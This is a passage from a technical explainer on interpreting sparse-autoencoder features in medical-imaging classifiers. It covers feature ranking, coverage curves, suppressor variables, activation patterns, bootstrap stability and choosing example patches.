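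Another problem with implied weights is that they depend on how the SAE happened to divide the embedding space. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even when every vector in the data is a multiple of a single direction $v$, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly, and the features of one can be almost at right angles to those of another. The proof uses pairs of features that lean to opposite sides of $v$ and are active together, so that their components perpendicular to $v$ cancel.

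Suppose a tissue pattern lies along $v$, and the SAE represents it with two such features, 60 degrees from $v$ on opposite sides, each with activation 1. The dense classifier has weight 1 along $v$ and weight 2 along the sideways direction, which it learned from other patterns. The implied weights are then 0.5 + 1.73 = 2.23 and 0.5 − 1.73 = −1.23. The contributions correctly add up to 1, but the list shows one feature that strongly raises the risk and another that lowers it, even though the tissue contains one pattern with a moderate effect. If the SAE had a single feature along $v$, its implied weight would be 1.

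Builders can get rid of the leftover by training a new classifier on the sparse features. But the list then explains the new classifier. If the hospital keeps using the old one, that classifier's predictions are still only partly explained.

### By weight, by spread or by patient

Most published panels, including the one by Witte and colleagues, rank features by raw weight. This is misleading if the features vary over different ranges. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for the software library scikit-learn, demonstrates the problem with a model that predicts wages from survey data. Union membership had the largest coefficient, more than three times as large as those of age and experience. But union membership can only be 0 or 1, whereas ages differ by decades. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation (SD) of its variable ranks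 age, experience and education as the most influential.

Similarly, sparse features differ in range because some are active on most patches of most patients and others on a few patches of a few patients. In an invented example, feature A responds to dead tissue, which most patients don't have, and feature B responds to a common kind of connective tissue.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
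| Weight | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean pooled activation | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| SD of pooled activation | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Weight × SD | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One patient's pooled activation | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| That patient's contribution | 4.0 × 0.28 = 1.12 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |

Feature A ranks first by weight, feature B by weight times standard deviation, and feature A again for this patient. All three rankings are valid, but they measure different things.

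The weight is how much the logit would change if the feature rose by one unit and all the others stayed the same. For feature A, one unit is 20 standard deviations, so probably no patient will ever show that large a rise. The unit is also somewhat arbitrary. An SAE could double a feature's activations and halve the length of its direction without changing the reconstruction, and the classifier would then need half the weight to make the same predictions. At a minimum, builders should scale all directions to length one before they compare weights.

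The training method can also affect the raw weights. Witte and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and stopped training early. With such an optimiser, the weight of a feature with tiny activations can move about as far from its starting value as the weight of a feature with large ones. Some large weights may therefore belong to features that hardly affect any prediction.

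Weight times SD measures how much a feature contributes to the differences between patients in a particular cohort. This is usually what people mean when they ask which features the model relies on, so it is the better default for a list that describes the model as a whole. The SD depends on the cohort, so the ranking can change at another hospital even though the model is the same. If feature A were active in many more patients there, its SD might rise to 0.1, and it would rank above B.

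Dividing each feature by its SD before fitting has the same effect on the ranking if the classifier has no penalty on its weights. With a penalty, scaling also changes the model, because an unscaled rare feature needs a large weight to have any influence and the penalty discourages large weights. Scaling removes this disadvantage, but it also greatly inflates nearly dead features, so it is best to remove those first.

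The third ranking explains why one patient's predicted risk differs from the average. For the patient in the table, feature A multiplies the predicted odds by about 3.1 and feature B by about 1.2. A pathologist reviewing this case should see feature A first, although a cohort-wide list might rank it low. The SD doesn't show how unevenly a feature's effect is distributed across patients. A feature that activates at 0.145 in 14% of patients and at zero in the rest would have feature A's mean and SD, but would contribute almost nothing to most patients' predictions. Builders can identify such features by counting how often each one is among a patient's ten largest contributions and adding that count to the cohort-wide list.

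Measuring contributions from the average matters because otherwise feature B would contribute 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60 for an average patient and feature A only 0.08. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, mentions this product of weight and mean as "level importance" and separates it from measures based on variance. A feature with the same activation in every patient can score high on level importance, but it can't help the model tell patients apart.

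Experiments on language models show that ranking features by weight can miss ones that contribute heavily to a change in the prediction. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) trained linear safety classifiers on the SAE features of two models, kept the classifiers fixed, and then changed the wording or context of the prompts. Without looking at the weights, they selected features whose activations changed strongly and consistently. On average, these features contributed about twice as much to the change in the logit as the features with the largest weights. They also contributed more than other features of similar weight, averaging 0.240 against 0.022 in one model and 0.370 against 0.022 in the other. A patient who differs from the cohort average is comparable to a reworded prompt, so large weights are likely to be a poor guide to that patient's prediction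 too.

### Testing each feature on its own

One can also rank features without a classifier, by comparing their activations between patients with and without the disease. Tamura, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Patch-level phenotype identification via weakly supervised neuron selection in sparse autoencoders* with SAE-1N, a method that keeps only one feature.

They first trained a BatchTopK SAE on patch embeddings. For every slide and every feature, they took the maximum activation over all patches, since a tumour may occupy only a small fraction of a slide and an average would dilute it. They then compared the slides with and without a tumour using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances:

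$$t_j = \frac{\bar a_j^{+} - \bar a_j^{-}}{\sqrt{s_{+,j}^2/n_+ + s_{-,j}^2/n_-}}$$

Each feature's t-statistic is the difference between its mean slide-level activations in the two groups, divided by the standard error of that difference, which is computed from the groups' variances and sizes. SAE-1N keeps the feature with the lowest p-value and uses its activation to mark individual patches as tumour or normal. Selecting the feature requires only one label per slide.

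The team compared the marked areas with outlines drawn by experts, using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of both areas (1 is perfect agreement). On Camelyon16, 399 lymph node slides for detecting breast cancer metastases, the single feature scored 0.614. The best competitor, a slide classifier that learns an attention weight for each patch, scored 0.555. On PANDA, more than 10,000 prostate slides from two institutions, SAE-1N scored 0.571 and the same competitor 0.578. With each institution's data taken separately, SAE-1N came first by a small margin, scoring 0.638 against 0.620 for the next best method at Radboud and 0.513 against 0.502 at Karolinska.

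The attention-based methods are at a disadvantage in this comparison because they can classify a slide from a few conspicuous patches, so they don't need to mark the whole tumour. Their attention scores are also relative to the other patches on the same slide, whereas a feature's activation has the same scale on every slide. SAE-1N's success depended on the foundation model. On Camelyon16, the selected feature clearly separated tumour patches from normal ones with embeddings from CONCH, which was trained on pathology images paired with captions. It failed to do so with embeddings from UNI, which was trained on pathology images alone, or from a network trained on everyday photographs.

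SAE-1N shows that one sparse feature can mark tumour tissue fairly well when the label is whether a tumour is present. Relapse within five years is a harder case, because no patch shows relapse the way a patch can show a metastasis, and the prediction may have to combine many weak signs.

Testing each feature on its own also can't show how a classifier with thousands of inputs uses that feature. A fitted weight describes the feature's effect with all other features held constant, while the t-test ignores the others. In the scikit-learn example, wages rise with age when age is considered alone, but age has a negative coefficient in the model, which also includes experience. A sparse feature's t-statistic and weight can likewise have opposite signs if features are correlated or if one acts as a suppressor for another. The t-statistic is still a useful extra column in the list because readers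 can spot such cases by the difference in sign.

Nakka's ranking also ignores the classifier's weights. It sorts features by their average activation on images that show the finding, without subtracting the average on images that don't. One feature that responded to a background region was strongly active in both groups. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on irrelevant features, but the activity alone doesn't show that. A feature with nearly the same pooled activation on every image adds nearly the same amount to every image's logit, so it barely changes how patients rank. Sorting by weight times SD would have put such a feature far down the list.

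### Plotting coverage against list length

However the builders rank the features, they should show how much of the prediction the list accounts for. The simplest way is to shorten the full model to its first $K$ features, keep their weights, and set every other feature to its cohort average. If $L$ is the list, the shortened logit is

$$s_K = b + \sum_{j\in L} w_j\,\bar h_j + \sum_{j\notin L} w_j\,\mu_j.$$

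Setting the other features to zero would give the same AUROC for a sparse linear classifier, because it shifts every patient's logit by the same amount. But it would distort the probabilities. For example, zeroing feature B would lower the average patient's logit by 0.60.

Builders should fix the order of the features on training patients, then compute $s_K$ for held-out patients at lengths such as 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on up to the full dictionary. They can plot two curves against $K$. The first is the AUROC of the shortened model, with a horizontal line for the full model. The second is the share of the logit's variance that the list explains:

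$$C_K = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s - s_K)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

If the features are uncorrelated, this share is easy to compute from the ranking. As Grömping explains, each feature adds (weight × SD)² to the variance. If feature A adds 0.04, feature B adds 0.09, and the model has no other features, a list with only B covers 69% of the variance. If the features are correlated, each pair adds another term that can be negative, so $C_K$ can fall as the list grows. For a dense classifier, $s$ should include the leftover. Unless the leftover is zero, the curve will end below 1, and the remaining gap is the share that no list of these features can explain.

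The two curves can look very different. For example, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.70 might use 100 independent, roughly normally distributed features that are equally important and equally informative. Ten of them would cover about a tenth of the logit's variance, but their AUROC would be about 0.57, which is 81% of 0.70. A report that ten features "recover 81% of performance" would be correct, even though the list leaves out nine tenths of the logit's variance. Much of the 81% is there because guessing already has an AUROC of 0.5.

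The 87.8% that Wesp and colleagues recovered with ten features on CT and MRI slices should be read with this in mind. That result was for BiomedParse, a foundation model for biomedical images. With DINOv3, a general-purpose model, they recovered 82.4%. The task was to recognise anatomy from the top 1, 3, 10 or 50 features, and gains diminished beyond ten. The best SAE had an R² (explained variance) of 0.941. The last two columns of the table are derived from the percentages recovered.

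| Foundation model | AUROC, dense embedding | Share recovered with ten features | AUROC, ten features | Share of the gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.907 | 87.8% | 0.796 | 73% |
| DINOv3 | 0.912 | 82.4% | 0.751 | 61% |

An AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level, would already count as recovering 55% of the dense AUROC. BiomedParse with untrained, random weights reached an AUROC between 0.606 and 0.651, or roughly 70% of the dense value. The ten features therefore carry a lot of information, but less than the recovery percentage suggests.

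The untrained network also shows why R² can't replace a coverage curve. SAEs trained on its embeddings reached R² values of up to 0.915, matching many of those for the real model, although the embeddings were little use for recognising anatomy. DINOv3 had a lower R² than BiomedParse throughout (0.649 to 0.841, against 0.890 to 0.941) but classified slightly better.

Wesp and colleagues don't explain how they chose the ten features, so it is unclear whether a full classifier would have ranked the same ones highest. Their images showed normal anatomy, and the tasks were anatomical, such as recognising which organs are present. An organ fills a large part of a slice and looks similar in most people. Ten features may cover much less of a prediction about relapse, where the evidence is subtler and the full model's AUROC may be only about 0.7.

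Nakka's mammography curves come from a fixed classifier. Nakka kept the most active features for each class, set all others to zero, and found that about ten per class nearly restored the original AUROC in several cases. The sets for the two classes can differ, so this may mean up to twenty features in total. At least one of the network's two versions had been fine-tuned for the findings in question, which made a few features stand out. A frozen pathology foundation model may spread the relevant information across more features.

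For an individual patient, coverage needs a slightly different calculation, because contributions with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose the list for the patient in the table shows features A and B, which add 1.27 to the logit, while 200 other features subtract 0.005 each. The patient's logit is only 0.27 above average, so a reader who sees only A and B will greatly overestimate the predicted risk. To prevent this, the builders can add a row for all other features combined (here −1.00) and, for a dense classifier, another for the leftover. They can also report the listed features' share of the total absolute contribution, which is 1.27 out of 2.27, or 56%.

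Mei and Ma calculated this kind of share for their language models after averaging each feature's contribution over several rewordings. The 20 features with the strongest consistent changes in activation accounted for 43% of the total in one model and 56% in the other. When they instead chose features by their contributions on a separate set of rewordings, the share rose above 90%. Ranking by contribution can therefore let a list of the same length cover far more.

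### Why a short list that predicts well may describe another model

There are two ways to test a list of ten features. One is to shorten the full model, as above, which keeps the original weights and shows how much of the model's logit the ten features account for. The other is to train a new classifier on only those ten features. The new classifier will usually have a higher AUROC than the shortened model because training can adjust the ten weights to make up for what is missing. Its performance shows that the ten features contain enough information to predict the outcome, but the full model may get that information from other features.

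Witte and colleagues set 3,500 of their 3,840 sparse features to zero and retrained the relapse classifier on the remaining 340. They had chosen the 3,500 by their weights in a classifier that distinguished the two scanners, without regard to relapse. On the main scanner, the retrained classifier had an AUROC of 0.692, the same as the classifier with all 3,840 features. Its list of top features can't include any of the 3,500, though any of them could have ranked near the top of the full model's list. Two classifiers can therefore predict relapse equally well and have quite different lists of top features.

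The same can happen with ten features, especially if they are chosen by searching for the ten that predict best together. Such a search favors features that complement each other and needs only one from any group that carries the same information. A full classifier with a penalty on squared weights tends to spread its weight over the whole group instead. The search may even select a feature whose weight in the full model is close to zero.

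Two models with the same AUROC can also disagree about individual patients. Before using a short model to explain a full one, the builders should check how closely the two models' logits correlate on held-out patients. If the correlation is 0.98, the short list is a reasonable summary of the full model's behaviour, though not of how it computes its predictions. If it is 0.7, the short model accounts for only about half of the variance in the full model's logit.

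If a ten-feature classifier predicts about as well as the full one, there is a good case for using it in the clinic instead. Its list then covers the whole prediction, because the model has no other features. For a larger model, builders should plot the AUROC of the shortened and refitted versions in the same figure. If the refitted curve reaches the full model's AUROC at ten features while the shortened curve is still far below it, the ten features are good predictors, but much of the full model's prediction comes from features outside the list.

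## Why a large weight can mislead

A list of features can account for nearly all of a model's logit and still mislead readers about the disease. A linear classifier can improve its predictions by adding up evidence about the outcome, but also by subtracting noise from that evidence. Statisticians call a feature a suppressor if it carries no signal about the outcome but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. A suppressor can have a very large weight, and the weight alone doesn't distinguish it from a feature that carries signal.

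### A stain feature that cancels noise

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used brain recordings to explain the problem. If one channel picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat, subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal.

The same arithmetic applies to stained tissue. Let $T$ be a tumour signal that determines the outcome and $D$ the strength of the stain. Suppose they are independent, each with variance 1. Activations are never negative, so we measure everything as a deviation from the cohort average. Feature 1 responds to tumour tissue but also rises with darker staining, and feature 2 responds only to the stain:

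$$x_1 = T + D, \qquad x_2 = D$$

The best weights are 1 and −1, because they recover the tumour signal exactly:

$$s = x_1 - x_2 = T$$

How darkly a slide is stained is independent of the outcome, and staining it one unit darker raises both features by 1 without changing the score. But feature 2 ties for first place in a list sorted by the size of the weights, and its panel shows nine darkly stained patches, so a reader may wrongly conclude that dark staining indicates a low risk or that the model uses the stain as a shortcut.

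Suppose the builders delete feature 2 to remove the supposed stain shortcut and keep the other weight fixed. The score becomes $T + D$, which has variance 2 and covariance 1 with the signal, so its correlation with the signal falls from 1 to $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. Refitting doesn't help, because it only rescales the remaining feature, which leaves the correlation unchanged. Darker slides now get higher risk scores, a dependence on stain that the original score didn't have.

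Explanations for single patients have the same problem. If a patient has an average tumour signal and a slide that is two units too dark, feature 1 contributes +2 and feature 2 contributes −2. Switching to another explanation method may not help. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for the output of many explainable AI (XAI) methods in a two-feature problem like this one. Most methods gave the suppressor (here, feature 2) some importance. One was SHAP, a popular method whose usual version, in a linear model, multiplies a feature's weight by its deviation from the average. Deleting or shuffling the suppressor also made predictions worse. An ablation test would therefore correctly show that the model relies on feature 2, but it would not show that the stain matters to patients.

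A model that relies on a real shortcut fails when the cue disappears or its relation to the label changes, but a model that uses a suppressor may not. *Feature salience* (2026) reports experiments on images with added watermarks or changes in lightness. Models trained on balanced data did equally well on images without these manipulations, and the paper warns that a watermark can receive high importance only because it acts as a suppressor. Likewise, the stain classifier would work in a laboratory where every slide has the same tint, because the tint would still cancel. Giving every slide the same tint is different from deleting the stain feature from the model.

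### How high a suppressor can rank

A suppressor's weight can exceed the weight of the feature it corrects. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two groups differ only in channel 1, and channel 2 is the suppressor. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the group label, and channel 2 alone has 0.04. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92, with twice as much weight on channel 2 as on channel 1. Both weights are positive, so a negative sign does not reliably identify a suppressor.

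Wilming and colleagues give the general formula for two features. If the noise in the features has standard deviations (SDs) $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the weights have the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

The ratio is large when the suppressor varies little. With $c = -0.8$, $s_1^2 = 1$ and $s_2^2 = 0.15$, the weights are about 0.4 for the informative feature and 0.9 for the suppressor. Multiplying each weight by its feature's SD gives about 0.62 and 0.35, which reverses the ranking. In this two-feature model, a suppressor can come close to the informative feature by that measure but can never overtake it.

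When many features respond to staining, a feature that detects only the stain can top the list even though the score doesn't depend on the stain. Staining affects a whole slide, so it probably disturbs many features at once. Suppose ten features each respond to a different tumour signal plus the same stain, an eleventh responds only to the stain, and the outcome depends on the sum of the ten tumour signals. Each tumour feature gets weight 1, and the stain feature needs weight −10 to cancel the stain's effect on the other ten. If the stain and the tumour signals are independent and each has an SD of 1, the stain feature's weight times SD is 10 in absolute value, compared with 1.4 for each tumour feature.

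A penalty that favours sparse weights doesn't solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels arranged in a square, where the signal appeared in two corners and a disturbance overlapped it in one of them. They fitted logistic regression without a penalty, with an L1 penalty (on the absolute weights) and with an L2 penalty (on the squared weights). All three models put large weights on a corner that contained only the disturbance. The weights' correlation with the true signal map was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. The misleading weights were also highly stable across the datasets and would have passed a significance test.

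Ordinary clinical variables can act as suppressors too. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. Sex then gets a weight even if the disease is equally common in both sexes, and a clinician may mistake sex for a risk factor.

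In *Interpreting weights of multimodal machine learning models*, Winter, Goltermann and colleagues (2021) criticised a study that used model weights to argue that people with a history of childhood maltreatment have specific alterations in brain structure. The model's inputs also included psychopathology, socioeconomic status, age and scanning site. Winter and colleagues argue that well-known links between maltreatment and clinical variables probably explain the results. The same objection would apply to a pathology classifier that combines sparse features with clinical data.

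### Turning weights into an activation pattern

Weights describe how the score depends on the features. To find out which features vary with the score, we can reverse the question and describe each feature as a multiple of the score plus noise:

$$x_j = a_j\,s + \varepsilon_j,$$

where all quantities are deviations from their averages and $\varepsilon_j$ is uncorrelated with $s$. Multiplying both sides by $s$ and averaging over patients gives $\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, s) = a_j\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$. Because $s$ is the weighted sum of the features, this covariance equals $\sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k)\,w_k$. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the features,

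$$a = \frac{\Sigma\,w}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

Haufe and colleagues call $a$ the activation pattern and prove that every linear model has exactly one. (The term has nothing to do with the activations of an SAE.) In the stain example, feature 1 has variance 2, feature 2 has variance 1, their covariance is 1, and the score has variance 1. Therefore

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

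The tumour feature gets 1 and the stain feature gets 0. In the 64-channel simulation, the patterns correlated with the true map at 0.96 to 0.99.

The covariance of each pooled feature with the logit can be computed directly across held-out patients, without the full matrix, which would have over 14 million entries for 3,840 features. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which makes features with different ranges comparable. The two measures can rank features differently. A feature that varies a lot can have a large covariance with the logit even if the two are only weakly related, and a strong disturbance lowers the correlation of a feature that does carry the signal. Correlation is probably the better default for sparse features because their scale is partly arbitrary.

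The pattern shows which features vary with the model's output, including any the model doesn't use. Suppose a third feature equals $T$ and the model gives it weight 0. Its pattern value is 1, the same as for feature 1, but deleting it doesn't change any prediction. An explanation should therefore report both measures for each feature.

| Weight × SD | Correlation with the logit | Likely explanation |
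|---|---|---|
| Large | Clearly nonzero, same sign as the weight | The feature adds to the score and varies with it |
| Large | Near zero | The feature may be a suppressor |
| Near zero | Large | The feature varies with others that the model uses |
| Large | Clearly nonzero, opposite sign to the weight | The feature partly offsets correlated features |

If feature $j$ is a possible suppressor, the terms $\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, x_k)\,w_k$ show which features it offsets. In the stain example, the terms for feature 2 are +1 from feature 1 and −1 from itself. The explanation can then show the two features side by side, with a note that one corrects the other. Without such a note, the panel of dark patches is easy to misread. Wilming and colleagues warn that a pathologist who sees an importance map may look for familiar patterns in it and ignore unfamiliar ones.

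### Why patterns can't replace weights

Someone who deletes every feature with a pattern value near zero would delete the stain feature and spoil the model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that people want explanations for different purposes. A developer may want to know which features a model uses in order to remove the rest, while a physician may want to know whether the model relies on features without biological relevance. They argue that no current method serves all these purposes. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* recommends using transformed models like the pattern only for interpretation, not in place of the classifier. In the stain example, using the pattern as weights would give the score $T + D$, with its correlation of 0.71.

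Another objection is that the pattern may add little to testing each feature on its own. For a model fitted by ordinary least squares, Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the label, which anyone can compute without a model. This proportionality no longer holds exactly for logistic regression or with a penalty. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend patterns to non-linear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They insist on using the model's output, because using the true label would explain the task instead of the model. The difference matters for relapse, where even a useful classifier makes many mistakes and its output may vary with features that have little to do with relapse.

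The pattern also depends on how well the model separates signal from noise. If a penalty shrinks the stain feature's weight from −1 to −0.8, the score becomes $T + 0.2D$ and its covariance with the stain feature is 0.2. This correctly reflects that the model now gives slightly higher scores to darker slides, but it would be wrong to infer that the stain is related to the disease. Haufe and colleagues suggest checking the model's accuracy before deciding whether to interpret its pattern.

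The most serious objection for clinical data is that the pattern changes with the cohort. Suppose a hospital that treats sicker patients also stains its slides darker, so that $T$ and $D$ have a correlation of 0.3. A model with weights 1 and −1 still has the score $T$, so staining a slide darker still doesn't change the score. But the stain feature now has a correlation of 0.3 with the score and looks like a shortcut again. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that real suppressors probably have some correlation with the outcome. A nonzero pattern value is therefore a reason to test whether the score changes with the stain, for example by staining neighbouring sections of the same tissue differently.

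### Correlated features share or swap weights

Weights can also mislead when several features carry the same signal. For example, if the SAE splits a lymphocyte feature into two that are nearly identical after pooling, the prediction depends almost entirely on the sum of their weights, $W$, so the penalty largely determines each feature's share of $W$.

Feature splitting can push a pattern off the list, because an L2 penalty favours dividing the pattern's weight equally between near-duplicate features. Suppose a single lymphocyte feature would have weight 1.2 and rank third, and the tenth feature on the list has weight 0.7. If the lymphocyte feature were split into two near-duplicates, each would get a weight of about 0.6 and both would miss the top ten. Gradient descent without a penalty can have a similar effect, because identical features with the same starting weight get identical updates.

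An L1 penalty adds up the absolute weights, and this total is $W$ however the two features divide it, as long as neither weight is negative. A tiny advantage on the training patients can then give one feature all the weight and the other none. The choice is almost arbitrary, and replacing a few patients could reverse it. A reader who sees only the selected feature may mistake some detail of its panel for the reason it received the weight.

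If the model has no penalty and training runs to convergence, the individual weights of highly correlated features become unstable. In linear regression, a correlation of $r$ between two features multiplies the variance of their estimated weights by $1/(1-r^2)$ relative to uncorrelated features, which is about 10 for $r = 0.95$. Two weights that sum to 1.2 might come out as 4 and −2.8, making the second feature look like a suppressor. The pattern helps distinguish it from one. If both features have an SD of 1, their covariances with these two features' part of the logit are about 1.3 and 1.0, so both rise with it, whereas a pure suppressor would have a covariance of zero.

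### Counting how often a feature enters the top ten

A bootstrap, which refits the model on random resamples of the patients, shows how much the list depends on who happened to be in the training set. For a clinical classifier, it could work as follows:

1. Keep the SAE fixed. Draw patients at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the training set, and include all of a patient's slides or spots each time. Draw patients with and without relapse separately to keep their numbers constant.
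2. Refit the classifier from scratch, including any scaling and the choice of penalty. If this involves cross-validation, keep all copies of a patient in the same fold.
3. Rank the features by the same measure as in the published list, and record the top ten and the sign of each weight.
4. Repeat the first three steps 500 times.
5. For every feature in the published list, report how often it entered the top ten, the range of its ranks, and how often its weight kept the same sign. Add any unlisted feature that entered the top ten in more than, say, 30% of the resamples.

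With 500 resamples, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough. Features close to the cutoff will often have a share around 50%, since small changes can move them above or below it. A low share is therefore less worrying for the tenth feature than for the second.

If a feature enters the top ten in a high share of resamples, similar patients would probably have produced a similar list. The feature may still carry no signal, since the misleading weights in the simulation by Haufe and colleagues were also stable, and an SAE trained with another seed may not contain it. A low share is ambiguous because two near-duplicates under an L1 penalty may each enter the top ten in about half of the resamples, even though one or the other is there every time. To detect this, builders need to count how often groups of features appear, as well as single ones.

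### Grouping features before ranking

Builders can form the groups from the correlations between pooled activations across training patients, without using outcomes or weights. Clustering by direction, as in the BioScoring benchmark, finds many split features but misses features that have different directions yet rise and fall together across patients. Such features also share weight, because the classifier receives only the pooled values. Hierarchical clustering with complete linkage is suitable because it can guarantee that every pair within a group has a correlation above a chosen threshold, such as 0.8. That threshold is a convention, so it is worth checking whether the ranking changes much at 0.7 or 0.9.

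A group's contribution for one patient is the sum of its members' contributions, and the SD of this sum across patients can determine the group's place in the list. Two lymphocyte features with weights of 0.6, SDs of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 have a group SD of 1.18, almost the same as a single feature with a weight of 1.2 and an SD of 1. Adding the members' values of |weight| × SD would give a similar result here, but not if the weights have opposite signs. With weights of 4 and −2.8 and the same SDs and correlation, those values add up to 6.8, but the group's SD is only 1.6. The groups should stay the same in every bootstrap resample so that their top-ten shares are comparable with those of single features.

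Suppressors complicate the choice of threshold. In the stain example, the tumour feature and the stain feature have a correlation of 0.71, so they form a group at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8. Their joint contribution is exactly $T$, which describes the model better than two separate rows with opposite weights. If the threshold separates them, the list should at least show that they belong together.

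Each feature in a group needs its own panel of images. Lymphocytes and plasma cells often increase together in inflamed tissue, so their features may be grouped even though their patches look different. The fitted weights would then not justify a heading that mentions only lymphocytes, because the data barely determine how the weight should be split between the two features.

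## Retrieving patches and tissue spots, and what the top examples leave out

After choosing which features to list, the builders of an explanation must choose pictures for each one. Published explanations often use only a handful. *SCALE* represents each feature by its ten highest-activating patches, and Witte and colleagues show three images per feature from each of two scanners. Kim and colleagues count about 10,000 features that are each active on more than 0.1% of their 120 million patches. That is more than 120,000 patches per feature, so ten pictures would show fewer than one in 10,000 of the patches that activate it.

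The ten top-ranked patches depend on how the builders search, and the choice can affect later analysis as well as the display. *SCALE* averages the sparse codes of its ten patches into a prototype and uses it to simulate changes to a slide, so unusual patches produce an unusual prototype.

### Which images to search

The best collection for the main panel is the type of tissue the classifier is used on, from patients who were not in the training set. A large public collection has more variety, but if the search covers 32 cancer types, the top patches for a prostate classifier may come from organs the classifier is never used on.

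Builders should also apply the same quality filters to the search as to the classifier's input. If they remove folded or blurred patches only from the search, the panel can't show that a feature responds to folds or blur. They should also report the size of the collection, because the top nine of ten million patches are usually more extreme than the top nine of ten thousand, even if both collections contain the same mix of tissue.

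The clearest evidence that the choice of collection matters comes from a language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed people the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, a network that turns text into vectors, and asked what the sentences had in common. People often saw a clear pattern, but the top sentences from a different collection of text suggested a different pattern for the same neuron. The same happened with directions that combine several neurons.

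Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the fact that common text collections cover only narrow slices of the possible sentences. The top examples for a direction are the sentences in a collection whose embeddings lie farthest along it, so two collections that occupy different regions of the space can have very different top examples.

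The same could easily happen with tissue. Suppose a feature responds to small, dark, round nuclei packed closely together. The top patches would probably show lymphocytes in prostate tissue, but in a collection that includes brain tissue they might show cerebellar granule cells, which are neurons. Either set of patches would make the feature look monosemantic and suggest too narrow a description of it.

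BERT's neurons are dense, so the result may not carry over fully to sparse features. The builders can easily check by repeating the search on a second collection, such as another hospital's slides, and comparing the two panels. If the panels differ, the builders should write a description that covers both or state which tissue it applies to.

### Patches or whole spots

Witte and colleagues retrieved the tissue microarray spots with the highest mean activation for features that distinguish the two scanners, and the single patches with the highest activation for features that predict relapse. This makes sense visually, because a scanner affects a whole image while a suspicious gland may fill one patch. But their relapse classifier also takes the mean over each spot, and the patches with the highest activation may not come from the spots with the highest mean.

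If spot A has 100 patches that all have activation 0.5, and spot B has one patch at 10 and 99 at zero, their pooled values are 0.5 and 0.1. With a positive weight, the feature raises the predicted risk five times as much for A as for B. But B has the top patch, and A would not appear in a panel of top patches.

A mean-pooled classifier receives a feature's mean activation over each spot, so ranking whole spots by that mean is the better way to show which patients the feature affects most. Whole spots are also better for showing patterns that extend over many patches, such as tint or the arrangement of glands. Patches are better for identifying the cells or structures the feature responds to. They also suit a max-pooled classifier, where each patient's top patch alone determines the pooled value. For a mean-pooled classifier, both are worth showing. Whole slides are usually too large to print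 in detail, but a small overview next to a few patches from the same slide serves the same purpose as a spot.

Builders can add an activation map, which colours each part of a spot according to the feature's activation there. If the SAE receives one embedding per patch, the map has one value per patch. Zafeiriou and colleagues made finer maps by dividing each tile, about 128 micrometres wide, into 16 parts with separate embeddings, so each value covers an area about 32 micrometres wide, or a few cells across. They smoothed the maps for display but used the raw values for detection.

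They also kept the colour scale of the maps fixed across images. If the software rescales the colours for every image, a spot with a maximum activation of 0.1 looks as intense as one with a maximum of 5. Even a fine map may not show what caused an activation, because they used a transformer, in which the embedding of each small part of a tile also draws on the rest of the tile. A square may therefore be bright because of something next to it.

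### A procedure for retrieving the images

1. Choose the collection before looking at any pictures, and record how many patients, sites and patches it contains.
2. Compute the feature's activation on every patch. To rank spots, average over the same patches that the classifier pools, including any background.
3. Sort the images and go down the list from the top. Accept an image only if its patient has no image in the panel yet and its site has fewer than a third of the places. Count the images skipped on the way.
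4. Show each patch with some surrounding tissue, and draw a line around the patch itself.
5. Add an activation map, with one colour scale for all images.
6. Print the activation next to each patch, along with the pooled value of the spot or slide it came from.

The limits in step 3 are conventions, and a collection from only two hospitals needs a looser per-site limit. The number of skipped patches is also informative, because if the builders have to skip 300 patches from one patient to fill nine places, the feature may respond to something peculiar to that patient.

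Selecting for variety is an alternative to a cap. Wesp and colleagues took the 20 CT or MRI images with the highest activation and kept the five that were least alike. This removes near-duplicates, which are common among neighbouring slices of a scan, but five dissimilar images can still come from one patient.

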